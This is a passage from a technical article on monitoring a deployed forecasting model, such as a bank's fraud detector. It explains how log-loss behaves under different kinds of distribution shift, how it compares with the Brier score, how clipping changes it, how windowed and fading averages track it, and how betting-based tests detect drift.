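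Score comparisons are much weaker when the cases differ. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), which discusses football prediction tournaments among mathematicians at the University of York, concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores between tournaments whose events have different frequencies. Comparing a model's June average with its December average has the same problem. ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, adjusts scores for question difficulty to address this, as Epoch AI explains. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls this a serious attempt, but objects that the comparison with its own human forecasters is still an extrapolation, because the humans answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems now answer different ones. Any difficulty adjustment relies on an estimate of how hard each question was, and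 an error in that estimate affects the score.

A poor reference can mislead. A forecaster that always predicts 0.5 loses 0.693 nats on every case, easy or hard, so subtracting its loss does not adjust for difficulty, and the excess rises in the harder phase exactly as the raw loss does. Such a reference still gives a useful minimum standard. Ferrer and Ramos divide a system's average log-loss by that of a naive forecaster that knows only the class frequencies in the test data. If the result is above 1, the developer should discard or recalibrate the system. If the two outcomes are equally common, the example model's result is 0.47 in the stable phase, 0.88 in the harder phase and 1.10 in the overconfident phase. For live monitoring, the naive forecaster should use only the frequencies seen so far, since the final ones are not yet known.

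A reference can also share the model's faults. If the bank uses last year's version of its fraud detector as the reference, both versions may give 0.9 throughout the overconfident phase. The excess is then zero, although each version has a divergence of 0.154.

Worse, the reference may fail more badly than the model. Suppose it always gives 0.95. In the stable phase it loses 0.346 nats per case, so the model's excess is −0.02. In the overconfident phase the reference loses 0.935 and the model's excess falls to −0.17. The comparison makes the model look better as it gets worse, so the two losses are worth plotting separately, along with their difference.

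Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, compares a forecaster with an ideal strategy that may compute for an infinite time. That strategy would in theory be a perfect reference, but no bank can run it. A simple model retrained on recent cases is probably a good practical choice, because it can adapt to changes that a frozen model misses. Using two references built in different ways makes a shared fault less likely.

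### How each kind of shift moves the loss

Covariate shift changes only the mixture of inputs, so if the model is frozen, the entropy and divergence at any particular input stay the same. The average loss rises if more cases come from inputs where the outcome is unpredictable or where the model learned the relation between input and outcome badly.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the patients become younger, the shift is benign, because the training data include many young adults, whose risk is lower and easier to predict, so both entropy and divergence should fall. If the hospital starts to receive patients much older than those in the training data, the model has to extrapolate and its divergence may rise sharply.

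Covariate shift can raise even a perfect model's log-loss. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulate points in a square, where a point's class depends on whether it lies inside a quarter circle around one corner, with some noise near the boundary. The points then move towards that corner. Podkopaev and Ramdas call this shift benign because a model that separates the classes well still does so afterwards. But more points now lie near the boundary, where the noise makes the class uncertain, so a perfect forecaster's log-loss would rise while its divergence stayed at zero.

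Label shift changes the correct probability for a given input, so a frozen model's divergence usually increases somewhat. Entropy often falls when one outcome becomes rare and rises when outcomes become more balanced.

These changes can cancel exactly. In the earlier clinic, where half the patients are ill, the correct forecast gives a probability of 0.9 to "ill" if the patient has a fever and 0.9 to "not ill" otherwise. Suppose the share of ill patients falls to one in ten and the model keeps its old forecasts. It is still right for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, so its average loss remains 0.325 nats. But the entropy has fallen to 0.179 because the cases are easier to predict, and the divergence has risen from zero to 0.146. A chart of the model's log-loss would be flat, even though its loss would now be 0.146 nats per case higher than that of a reference that uses the new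 frequency.

Label shift does little harm when the inputs separate the outcomes clearly. In another of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the two classes form round clouds whose centres are four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. The error rate of a model that was ideal for the original mixture rises only from about 2% to 3%.

Under concept shift, a frozen model that matched the old relation between input and outcome must diverge from the new one. In the earlier case of cats and dogs changing places, if the example model was right 90% of the time before, it is now right 10% of the time, and its loss rises from 0.325 to 2.083 nats. The whole increase is divergence, because entropy does not change. In Prinster and colleagues' hospital example, concept shift would occur if a new microbe caused especially severe disease in children.

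Concept shift can also lower the loss, so a falling log-loss does not show that the model still fits the current relation. If the relation becomes more predictable and the example model is now right 98% of the time but still gives 0.9, its loss falls to 0.149. About a third of that loss is divergence, because the model is now underconfident.

### A failing group inside a steady average

The average can also remain steady while the model fails badly for some people. Suppose that 1% of the bank's payments come through a new app that fraudsters have learned to exploit, and the model loses 5 nats on each. This means that it typically gives the actual outcome a probability below 1%. In the same month, small subscription renewals grow to 15% of traffic. They are new and easy, with a loss of 0.01 nats each. The other 84% of payments lose 0.325 as before. The average is

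0.84 × 0.325 + 0.01 × 5 + 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.325.

The failing payments now account for 15% of the total loss, but the average has not changed. Even without the easy payments, the failing ones would raise the average by only 0.047 nats, little more than the 0.04 that chance can produce over 1,000 cases.

Excess loss removes the masking if the reference predicts payments from the new app well, because it also predicts the subscription renewals well. If its average loss on the app payments is 0.325 nats, the model's overall excess is 0.047 nats per payment. The most direct remedy is to compute the loss separately for each group. About 100 of every 10,000 payments would come from the app, and their total loss would be around 500 nats instead of the usual 33. This works only if someone has thought to record the app as a group. The bank could track thousands of groups, but some of them would look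 bad by chance.

### Log-loss, Brier score and error rate

Error rate, the simplest of the common measures, is 10%, 30% and 30% in the three phases, so it cannot distinguish harder cases from overconfidence. It counts only whether the outcome the model considered more likely occurred, and so treats forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. It is still widely used. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff et al., 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy, which is one minus the error rate, was the most common measure at two of the conferences, while proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

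The Brier score does separate the phases. It is 0.09 in the stable phase, 0.21 in the harder phase and 0.25 in the overconfident phase, of which 0.04 comes from the model's own error. Always forecasting 0.5 also gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the overconfident model equals a coin toss by this measure, although it does better by error rate and worse by log-loss.

The measures disagree because they weight decision thresholds differently. Suppose the bank blocks a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds some threshold. The right threshold depends on how much blocking an honest payment costs compared with missing a fraud. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy amounts to judging the model at a threshold of 0.5, where the two errors cost the same. The Brier score averages the cost of errors over all thresholds, with equal weight on each. Log-loss gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1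 − c)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that log-loss and the Brier score can therefore rank forecasting methods differently.

The Brier score gives little weight to skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the 50% questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Another has no skill on rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions, and gets a better average of about 0.1. Under log-loss the two score almost the same, at 0.347 and 0.338 nats, if the second forecaster is calibrated and always equally confident on the 50% questions.

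No single weighting of decision thresholds suits every decision. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk threshold somewhere between 1.66% and 3%. One model had the worst overall log-loss (0.193, against 0.155 for a standard version) but was the best when they counted only thresholds in that range. So the overall log-loss can rise because of forecasts that would not change anyone's treatment.

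### The price of a confident miss

Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. If the model gives an outcome a one-in-a-million probability and it occurs, the loss is 13.8 nats, as much as 42 ordinary cases of the example model combined. The Brier score for the same miss is almost exactly 1, as much as 11 ordinary cases combined. The Brier score also hardly distinguishes degrees of overconfidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calculates that a miss at 0.99 confidence adds 0.98 to the Brier score and 4.6 nats to the log-loss. Raising the confidence to 0.999999 adds another 0.02 to the Brier score and triples the log-loss.

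This severity is useful when small probabilities matter. If a model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a disaster whose true chance is one in a thousand, the error raises the expected Brier score by only 0.1% but the expected log-loss by 75%. An insurer who set prices by those forecasts would be ruined, and log-loss reflects that. MacKay similarly defends the infinite penalty for a forecast of zero, on the grounds that a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome is bankrupt and no later success can help. The York tournaments switched from Brier scores to log scores after 2014, and some players who then gambled everything near the end finished with a score of minus infinity.

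Vovk proves that a forecaster that is optimal for a sequence under log-loss, in a sense taken from the theory of algorithmic randomness, is also optimal under a broad class of other proper losses, including the Brier score. The reverse is false, because log-loss can detect a persistent fault that has a negligible effect on the Brier score. Suppose an event never happens, and a forecaster gives it a probability of 1/t^0.75 on case t, starting with the second case. These probabilities shrink too slowly. The forecaster's total Brier score stays below 1.62 however long the sequence, but its total log-loss passes 120 nats within a million cases and grows without limit.

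The main practical objection is that the recorded outcome may be wrong. Suppose a fraud model correctly gives a payment a one-in-a-million chance of fraud, but the cardholder forgets the purchase and reports it as stolen. The model's loss on that payment is 13.8 nats. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% when an automated search system decides how forecasting questions turned out. They calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 5% of recorded outcomes are flipped, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an expected loss of 0.550 nats. One who never goes below 0.09 or above 0.91 does slightly better, at 0.545. Log-loss then measures how well the model predicts the recorded outcomes, including the errors, rather than how well it predicts fraud.

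A single case can also dominate the average. If one outcome in 100 cases occurs after the system gave it a probability of one in a million, that case alone adds 0.138 nats to the average, nearly as much as overconfidence at 0.9 in all 100 cases. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) shows that, under realistic assumptions, forecasts recalibrated by isotonic regression, a common method that can output probabilities of exactly zero, can be expected to incur an infinite loss eventually. Because the loss has no upper limit, statisticians cannot put a confidence bound on its expected value without further assumptions.

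### What clipping does

Engineers usually limit extreme losses by clipping, which replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, clips forecasts to between 10⁻⁶ and 1 − 10⁻⁶, so no loss can exceed 13.8 nats. A floor of 0.001 would lower the maximum to 6.9 nats.

Whether an honest forecast gets the best expected log-loss depends on how the probabilities are clipped. If the model clips its probabilities before issuing them, and they add up to 1, log-loss still favors honest forecasts within the permitted range. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that when the true probability lies outside that range, the best forecast is the nearest permitted value. If the scoring program instead clips both probabilities in the same way, an honest forecast remains optimal, but a forecast of zero, which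 expresses certainty, scores the same as a more cautious forecast at the floor.

Applying the floor only to the probability of the outcome that occurred is a mistake. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, gives an example with a floor of 0.001. Suppose the true chance of an outcome is 0.0005. If it occurs, the loss is 6.9 nats whether the forecast was 0.0005 or zero. If it does not occur, a forecast of zero has no loss and the honest forecast has a small one, so forecasting zero is the better strategy. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) warns that capping the loss makes it improper, and prefers mixing a little of a uniform distribution into the forecasts, which keeps every probability above zero.

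Clipping also removes some of the advantage of log-loss. Vovk shows that when all forecasts stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, the same forecasters are optimal, in his sense, under the Brier score and log-loss. The two scores can still have very different averages over a finite record.

The choice of floor can affect a reported average as much as the model does. If a model gives a probability of zero to something that happens once in 1,000 cases, that miss adds 0.007 nats to the average with a floor of 0.001, 0.014 with a floor of 10⁻⁶ and 0.035 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. An engineer who lowers the floor halfway through the year can therefore raise the log-loss even if the model and its cases stay the same. If the log keeps the original probabilities, engineers can recompute the whole record with one floor and check by hand the few cases that reached it.

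## How much of the past to count

A whole-history average describes past performance accurately, but it reacts slowly when performance changes. Suppose the example model handles 10,000 cases in its stable phase and then becomes overconfident, still giving 0.9 but being right only 70% of the time. After 1,000 overconfident cases its average loss is

(10,000 × 0.325 + 1,000 × 0.765) / 11,000 = 0.365 nats.

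The current loss has more than doubled, but the average has risen by only about an eighth. The average will not rise by half as much as the current loss did until the model has handled 10,000 overconfident cases, as many as there were stable ones. A longer stable record lengthens the delay. After 100,000 stable cases, the same 1,000 overconfident ones would raise the average only from 0.325 to 0.329.

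Cumulative log-loss grew by about 325 nats per 1,000 cases before the change and by 765 afterwards, so a plot of the total would bend sharply upwards. Averaging the loss over all 11,000 cases hides the bend. An engineer who wants the current loss has to average over recent cases and decide how many to include.

### Sliding windows and fading factors

A sliding window averages the last w losses and ignores the rest. If ℓ(i) is the loss on case i, the window average is

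W(i) = [ℓ(i − w + 1) + … + ℓ(i)] / w.

To update it, the monitoring program adds the newest loss and removes the one that has just left the window:

W(i) = W(i − 1) + [ℓ(i) − ℓ(i − w)] / w.

A fading factor reduces the weight of old losses gradually. The engineer picks a number α slightly below 1, and the program keeps two running totals that start at zero:

S(i) = ℓ(i) + α S(i − 1)

N(i) = 1 + α N(i − 1).

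The fading average is S(i)/N(i). A loss from k cases ago has weight αᵏ, so with α = 0.998 the weight is 0.82 after 100 cases, 0.37 after 500 and 0.14 after 1,000. The total weight N approaches 1/(1 − α), which here is 500. The program only needs to store two numbers, whereas a window needs w stored losses. With α = 1 the fading average is the whole-history average.

A shorter memory makes the estimate noisier. In the stable phase, the example model's loss is 0.105 nats nine times in ten and 2.303 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.66. The average over a window of 500 has a standard error of 0.66/√500, or about 0.03. The table compares several estimators, assuming 10,000 stable cases before the mean loss jumps from 0.325 to 0.765.

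| Estimator | Standard error in the stable phase | Cases needed to cover half the jump | Expected value 500 cases after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 0.007 | 10,000 | 0.346 |
| Window of 1,000 | 0.021 | 500 | 0.545 |
| Fading factor 0.998 | 0.021 | 346 | 0.603 |
| Window of 500 | 0.029 | 250 | 0.765 |
| Window of 100 | 0.066 | 50 | 0.765 |

The fading average has the same total weight as the window of 500, but it also includes older cases, which make it as steady as a window of about 1,000. It covers half the jump sooner than the window of 1,000 because it gives the newest cases the most weight. The older cases then slow it down, so it needs about 1,150 cases to cover 90%.

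How much of the past to count depends on the size of change that matters. A jump of 0.44 nats is nearly seven standard errors for a window of 100 cases, so even that short window would reveal it. A rise of 0.05 nats would be too small to distinguish from noise in that window, and the window would need about 2,800 cases for the rise to equal four standard errors. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off for drift detectors, where large windows may miss rapid changes and small windows may miss gradual ones.

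### Detecting drift with a forgetting average

Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues introduced windows and fading factors to prequential scoring at a conference in 2009 and described them fully in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms* (2012). They were first concerned with how early mistakes affect the score of a model that is still learning, but forgetting old losses also helps when the data drift.

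Gama and colleagues tested it on artificial streams from four data generators, each with one abrupt change after 32,000 or 128,000 cases. The learners were two versions of VFDT, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. One version predicts the most common class at each leaf, and the other can also use a simple probabilistic classifier there. They ran each of the eight pairs of stream and learner ten times.

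They used the Page-Hinkley test to decide when the error had risen. At each step, the test takes the monitored value, subtracts its average so far and a small allowance δ, and adds the result to a running total. It signals a change when the total is more than a threshold λ above its lowest point. They set δ to 0.1 and λ to 100.

When the test monitored the whole-history error, it missed the change in seven of the eight pairs. In the eighth, it took 19,698 cases on average to signal, compared with 836 when it monitored a fading average with α = 0.997. Across all eight pairs, the average delay with that fading factor ranged from 486 to 3,632 cases, and a window of 1,000 was slightly slower. With longer memories, the test took longer to signal, and on one pair it missed the change in one or two of the ten runs. None of the windows or fading factors produced a false alarm.

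The example model shows why the whole-history error did so badly. With the same test settings and no chance variation, its whole-history average log-loss would take about 3,600 overconfident cases to rise 0.1 above its own past mean. The test's total would start to climb only then, and the alarm would come after about 7,700 cases. With a 500-case window, the alarm would come after about 600.

Gama and colleagues also tried monitoring the ratio of a short-memory average to a long-memory one. With fading factors of 0.997 and 0.9994, this cut the average delays to between 198 and 856 cases, but the test missed the change in some runs. With windows of 1,000 and 5,000, it raised false alarms, including in five of the ten runs for the worst pair, and controlling these requires a rule based on different mathematics.

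These results come from counting each prediction as right or wrong, so a bank cannot use the delays to work out how long its own log-loss monitor would take. The paper's convergence theorems assume stationary data, independent examples and a learner that approaches the lowest achievable error. They show that forgetting does little harm when nothing changes, but the evidence for forgetting under drift comes from the experiments. Even on stationary data, convergence is only approximate if the memory is fixed, because the estimate stays noisy. For the example model, a fading factor of 0.998 leaves a standard error of 0.021 nats however long the bank waits.

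Such a detector can fail when applied to a score other than errors. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of forecasting the load on cloud computers, the Page-Hinkley test and two other classical detectors did no better in any of the four drift scenarios than never updating the model. *AdaptLSTM* attributes this partly to the detectors being designed for error rates between 0 and 1, whereas the study used a continuous measure of forecast error. Log-loss is also continuous, and the loss on a single case can reach 13.8 nats even after clipping. Before applying these tests to log-loss, an engineer should at least reset their allowances and thresholds to suit its scale.

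### How quickly real scores go out of date

In artificial streams, the experimenter decides when the data changes. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, used timestamped real-world text to measure how fast scores lose their value.

Their first experiment used log-loss. They took three large collections of web text, the longest running from 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate language model of 411 million parameters on each year of each collection. They then tested every model on every year. To remove differences in difficulty between years, they computed an excess loss:

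ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Here L(s, t) is the loss on year t of a model trained on year s. The reference forecaster is the model trained on the test year itself. Excess loss grew smoothly as the two years moved apart, and it grew faster when the training year came before the test year than when it came after. Deployment is always the harder case, because a model trained on the past has to predict the future.

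In the second experiment, Thomas and colleagues tried to predict each model's score on a dataset for the next year or month from its earlier scores on that dataset. They used 12 dated datasets, with tasks such as answering questions about the news, classifying patents, matching legal citations and rating the severity of software flaws. They tested 19 models, including 13 open models from four families and six variants that reason at length before answering. Predictions got steadily worse as the scores they were based on got older, and the largest errors grew most.

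In a smaller test with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, scores fell over time on one dataset and rose on another. A frozen model's old score can therefore be higher or lower than its current one.

Thomas and colleagues then compared the usual practice of averaging all the old scores with repeating the latest score and with several forecasting methods, including Chronos-2, a pretrained time-series model. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points. Its last column is for LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, on which they used published results for 28 models from May 2023 to April 2025.

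| Prediction method | 12 datasets, next year | 12 datasets, next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Linear trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

The historical mean was the worst method in every column. Using the latest score as the prediction instead cut the error by about a third for yearly predictions, a fifth for monthly ones and 45% on LiveCodeBench.

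Exponential smoothing applies a fading average to the scores of successive periods. It beat the latest score on the monthly data but not on the yearly data, probably because a month contains fewer examples, which makes its score noisier. On LiveCodeBench, performance changed so much that the latest month held most of the useful information, and none of the forecasting methods improved on it.

Old scores can also lead people to choose the wrong model. On a dataset where models classify research papers by title, choosing the model with the highest historical mean meant picking Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 target years, although a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in 10 of them. Across the datasets, taking into account when each yearly score was recorded roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two percentage points of accuracy.

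On monthly data, however, picking the model with the best latest score did worse than picking the one with the best historical mean, even though the latest score predicted performance more accurately. Much of its advantage in accuracy came from tracking ups and downs common to all the models, which do not affect their ranking. When Thomas and colleagues removed these common movements, the latest score's advantage over the historical mean fell from 20% to 3%, and Chronos-2's fell from 38% to 23%.

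The evidence has limits for a bank. Apart from the first experiment, the scores are mostly accuracy and similar measures, and the models answered dated test questions rather than live requests. All 19 models answered the same questions, so the 12 datasets provide far fewer independent tests than the number of models suggests. Many questions were older than the models, which may have seen the answers in training. To check for this on LiveCodeBench, Thomas and colleagues limited both the history and the targets to problems published after each model's training data ended. Predicting from the latest score still gave 39% less error than predicting from the historical mean.

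### Letting the data choose the window

The best window depends on how fast conditions are changing, which nobody knows in advance. If the expected loss moves by at most 0.0001 nats from one case to the next, as in an earlier calculation, drift can make an average over the last k cases wrong by up to about 0.0001 × k/2 nats. Chance typically makes it wrong by 0.66/√k nats. For the example model, the sum of these errors is smallest at about 350 cases, where drift contributes at most 0.018 nats and chance about 0.035.

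In general, if Δ is the largest change per case, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the resulting error to Δ^(1/3). If drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles. Han, Huang and Wang (2024) note in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* that this rate is known to be optimal, so if we can assume only that the change per case is at most Δ, no estimator can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

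An adaptive window changes its length as the data arrive. The best-known method is ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (2007) so that users would not have to guess how quickly their data change. ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of the current window and drops the older part when the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on its rates of false positives and false negatives.

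ADWIN is still in use. *Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams* (2026) applies it to the prequential errors of a model that predicts from a table of labelled examples. An alarm always comes after the change that caused it, so the method searches backwards for the likely start of the change and keeps only later examples.

Other researchers have asked how close an estimate of the current loss can come to the estimate from the best window. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) answered this with a doubling rule in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. The algorithm starts with the latest case and compares the averages over the last r and the last 2r cases. If they differ by no more than a threshold based on chance error, it moves on to 2r; otherwise it stops at r.

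Each window has an upper limit on its error, equal to the chance error plus the largest drift within the window. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, their rule's error is within a constant factor of the smallest such limit. The rule works without an advance limit on the speed of drift, which solved a problem that Hanneke and Yang posed in 2019. It also avoids estimating the drift directly, which is often impossible with only one case at each moment.

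Five hundred cases after its jump, the example model has an expected average loss of 0.765 over the last 256 cases, 0.754 over the last 512 and 0.540 over the last 1,024. The drop of 0.21 at the final doubling is about eight times its standard error, so a practical version of the rule would stop at 512, which is almost exactly right. The proof uses a much higher threshold. With standard bounds for losses in this range, it would exceed 1 nat, and the algorithm would keep doubling the window. The theorem guarantees how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but only up to a constant, so it is of limited help to a bank with a few hundred recent cases.

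Han and colleagues compare all possible windows instead. For each one, they estimate the chance error from the spread of the recorded losses, and the drift error by checking whether the window's average differs from the averages over shorter windows by more than chance allows. Their algorithm chooses the window with the smallest total. They prove that its error is, up to a logarithmic factor, as small as the best window would allow. If conditions changed abruptly some time ago and have been steady since, the estimate is nearly as good as if the date of the change were known.

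They tested the idea by using it to choose between prediction models. In one test, the models estimated the weekly share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, which drifts slowly. The best fixed window was 64 weeks. In another, the models predicted apartment prices in Dubai from 2008 to 2023, which changed more abruptly, and the best fixed window was four months.

In both tests, at least one fixed window had lower error than the adaptive method. On the papers, the adaptive method's error was 0.0024, against 0.0017 to 0.0067 for the fixed windows. On the apartments, it was 0.071, against 0.069 to 0.095. A fixed window of 256 periods did well on the papers but had the highest error on the apartments. For these experiments, Han and colleagues set to zero the part of their formula that depends on the range of the loss, so the proof does not strictly cover the version they ran.

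The theorem also requires a bounded loss, or one whose extreme values are very rare. Clipped log-loss meets this condition, but raw log-loss may not. Both this theorem and the one for the doubling rule assume that observations are independent even as their distribution changes. Fraud tends to come in bursts, which would make the average noisier than the formulas allow, so an adaptive window might shorten in response to chance variation.

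Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replace the window with wavelets, which describe a sequence as a sum of patterns at different time scales. Their method treats small pattern weights as noise, sets them to zero, and takes the latest value of the sequence rebuilt from the remaining patterns. With the simplest wavelets, it has a guarantee similar to that of the doubling rule. More elaborate wavelets can follow a steady trend, whereas any simple average must either cover a short period and be noisy or lag behind the trend.

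Engineers who prefer fading factors can run several at once and favor those that have performed best. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series*, do this when combining economic forecasts. For each factor, they discount each model's past log scores and give more weight to the models with the best discounted totals. They then score the combined forecasts that each factor produces and favor the factors that have done best. Economic data arrive slowly, so the factors are much lower than 0.998. A factor of 0.9 leaves a score from 11 periods ago with 31% of the weight of the latest one, while 0.7 leaves it with 2%. In their experiments, estimating the factor as the data came in was key to good performance.

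The same methods work on excess loss. Han and colleagues compare two models by applying their adaptive window to the difference between the models' losses. The best window is often longer for excess loss than for raw loss, because excess loss may stay constant when the cases become harder.

### When old conditions return

Weighting recent cases more heavily assumes that the recent past is the best guide to the present, but sometimes an older period is better. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) defines recurring drift as the return of an earlier relation between inputs and outcomes after a period with a different one. Models that keep updating a single set of parameters overwrite what they learned about the earlier relation.

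*Recall or Relearn?* (2026) measures how much accuracy a model can lose when it discards old examples. The model predicts from a limited table of labelled examples, and the oldest rows drop out as new ones arrive. When an old relation returned in three standard test streams, accuracy over the next five batches was between 0.17 and 0.51. It was at least 0.99 when the table contained past examples of that relation. However, clearing the table when a drift detector raised an alarm also restored performance in this test, because two batches were enough to refill it. Old examples are most valuable when new ones arrive too slowly to replace them.

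That experiment concerns the data a model learns from. A monitoring average recovers by itself, since a window of 500 cases fully reflects the returned conditions after 500 cases, but it gives the bank no warning before conditions change. Suppose the fraud detector's loss is 0.5 nats every December and 0.325 in the other months. At the end of November, a short window gives 0.325 and the average over the past year gives 0.34. Both are poor predictions for December. The best prediction is last December's 0.5, which a recency-weighted average has discarded and a whole-history average has diluted.

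The bank can avoid this by keeping the full dated log and using the recent average only to estimate the current loss. A fading average saves memory, but a list of past losses is so small that most banks have no reason to delete it. With the log, they can compare this December with earlier ones or fit a forecasting method that allows for seasons. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their windows ignore seasonal patterns and suggest this for further work. Bifet, Pfahringer and colleagues (2013) propose a compromise in *Efficient data stream classification via probabilistic adaptive windows*. They keep some older examples alongside the recent ones, so that a learner retains information about earlier conditions while it adapts to new ones.

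Thomas and colleagues similarly suggest sampling training data less often as it ages, but not discarding it. In their experiments, the importance of recency varied by subject. When they used five-year-old test results to choose between two ways of selecting training data, the results were no better than chance for general web text but still worked well for medical and scientific papers.

Using last December's figure also assumes that this December will resemble it. A bank with ten years of records for the same model could check how much its December losses vary from year to year, but a bank whose model has been running for 14 months has only one complete December in its log, which isn't enough to tell whether the rise was seasonal or a single bad month.

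## Turning the score into an alarm

An average over recent cases estimates the current loss, but the bank also needs a rule for deciding when a rise is large enough to investigate. Suppose it tests each day's payments separately and raises an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. Even if the model is fine, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after a day, 79% after 30 days and practically 100% after a year.

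Testing the whole record each day delays false alarms but doesn't prevent them, because the Z statistic eventually passes any fixed threshold even if every forecast is right. After 10,000 cases, the first 100 account for only 1% of the variance of Z, so each time the record grows a hundredfold, there is a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem with simulated coin tosses whose true chance of heads was 0.6. They computed a standard lower confidence bound that should exceed the true value at most 10% of the time. It stayed within that limit when they checked each sequence once, at a length fixed in advance. When they rechecked the bound as tosses arrived, the share of sequences with at least one error soon passed 10%. Making each successive check stricter, so that the error rates add up to 10%, restores the guarantee. But at every sample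 size they tried, the resulting bounds were looser than bounds built from bets.

### Betting against the model

Dawid and Vovk describe a test whose result the bank can check as often as it likes. A gambler starts with £1, never risks going into debt, and bets on each outcome at the odds implied by the model's forecast. If the forecasts are right, every bet is fair and no strategy has an expected profit, so a gambler who grows rich is evidence against the forecasts.

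Suppose the gambler, whom we can call the challenger, has a different set of probabilities, q, and divides the whole capital among the possible outcomes in proportion to them. At fair odds, £1 staked on an outcome to which the model gives probability p returns £1/p if it occurs. So when outcome x occurs, the capital changes from S(i − 1) to

S(i) = S(i − 1) × q(x)/p(x).

If the example model says 0.9 and the challenger says 0.7, a correct prediction multiplies the capital by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and an error multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the model really is right 90% of the time, the expected multiplier is

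0.9 × (0.7/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.3/0.1) = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

The same thing happens with any other probabilities, because the model's cancel and the challenger's add up to 1.

Dawid and Vovk call a process of this kind a farthingale. It resembles a martingale, but its expectations come from the issued forecasts, so nobody has to specify a joint distribution for the outcomes or assume they are exchangeable.

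Taking logarithms connects the bet to the running score:

ln S(n) = model's cumulative log-loss − challenger's cumulative log-loss.

The challenger is a reference forecaster, and the capital is the exponential of the model's cumulative excess loss. An excess loss of 3.0 nats gives a capital of £20.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, turns that gap into an error rate. If the model's forecasts are true, the probability that the capital ever reaches £c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the challenger stops betting once the capital reaches £20. All the bets are fair, so the expected capital at any deadline is still £1. Let r be the probability that the capital has reached £20 by then. The expected capital is at least £20r, so r cannot exceed 1/20. This is true for every deadline, so the bound holds however long the betting continues.

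A bank that raises an alarm at a gap of 3.0 nats therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would wait for a gap of 6.9 nats. Tests that limit false alarms in this way are called anytime-valid. The capital is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis under test is true. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only what the tester knows so far.

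### How long the alarm takes

In the overconfident phase, the example model still assigns 0.9 probability to its predictions but is right only 70% of the time. A challenger who assigns 0.7 gains 0.154 nats per case on average and needs about 20 cases to reach 3.0 nats. With 14 correct predictions and 6 errors, £1 would become £21.60. The actual time varies a lot, since three errors in a row are enough to turn £1 into £27.

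The choice of challenger matters more when the decline is small. If the model is right 80% of the time, a challenger that assigns 0.7 gains only 0.019 nats per case and needs about 160 cases to raise the alarm. If the model is right 85% of the time, this challenger scores worse than the model on average and will probably never raise the alarm, but one that assigns 0.85 would raise it after about 245 cases.

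The bank does not know the size of the decline in advance, but it can divide the initial £1 among several challengers and monitor their total, which is also an e-process. With ten challengers, each starts with a tenth of the money, which puts it 2.3 nats behind. The challenger that forecasts 0.7 needs about 15 more cases in the overconfident phase to make up the difference. A challenger can also use past cases to change q over time, provided it fixes each q before the outcome.

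The same bet can test a bank's forecasts of its own trading losses. Suppose each day a bank names a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A challenger who puts the frequency at 3% triples the capital on each day the loss is exceeded and loses about 2% of it on every other day. If the true frequency is 3%, the expected gain is 0.013 nats a day, and the capital should reach £20 after about 230 trading days. E-backtesting uses an e-process for backtesting, which is the checking of risk forecasts against recorded losses, so that a supervisor can act mid-year without invalidating the test.

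### Bets that start too early

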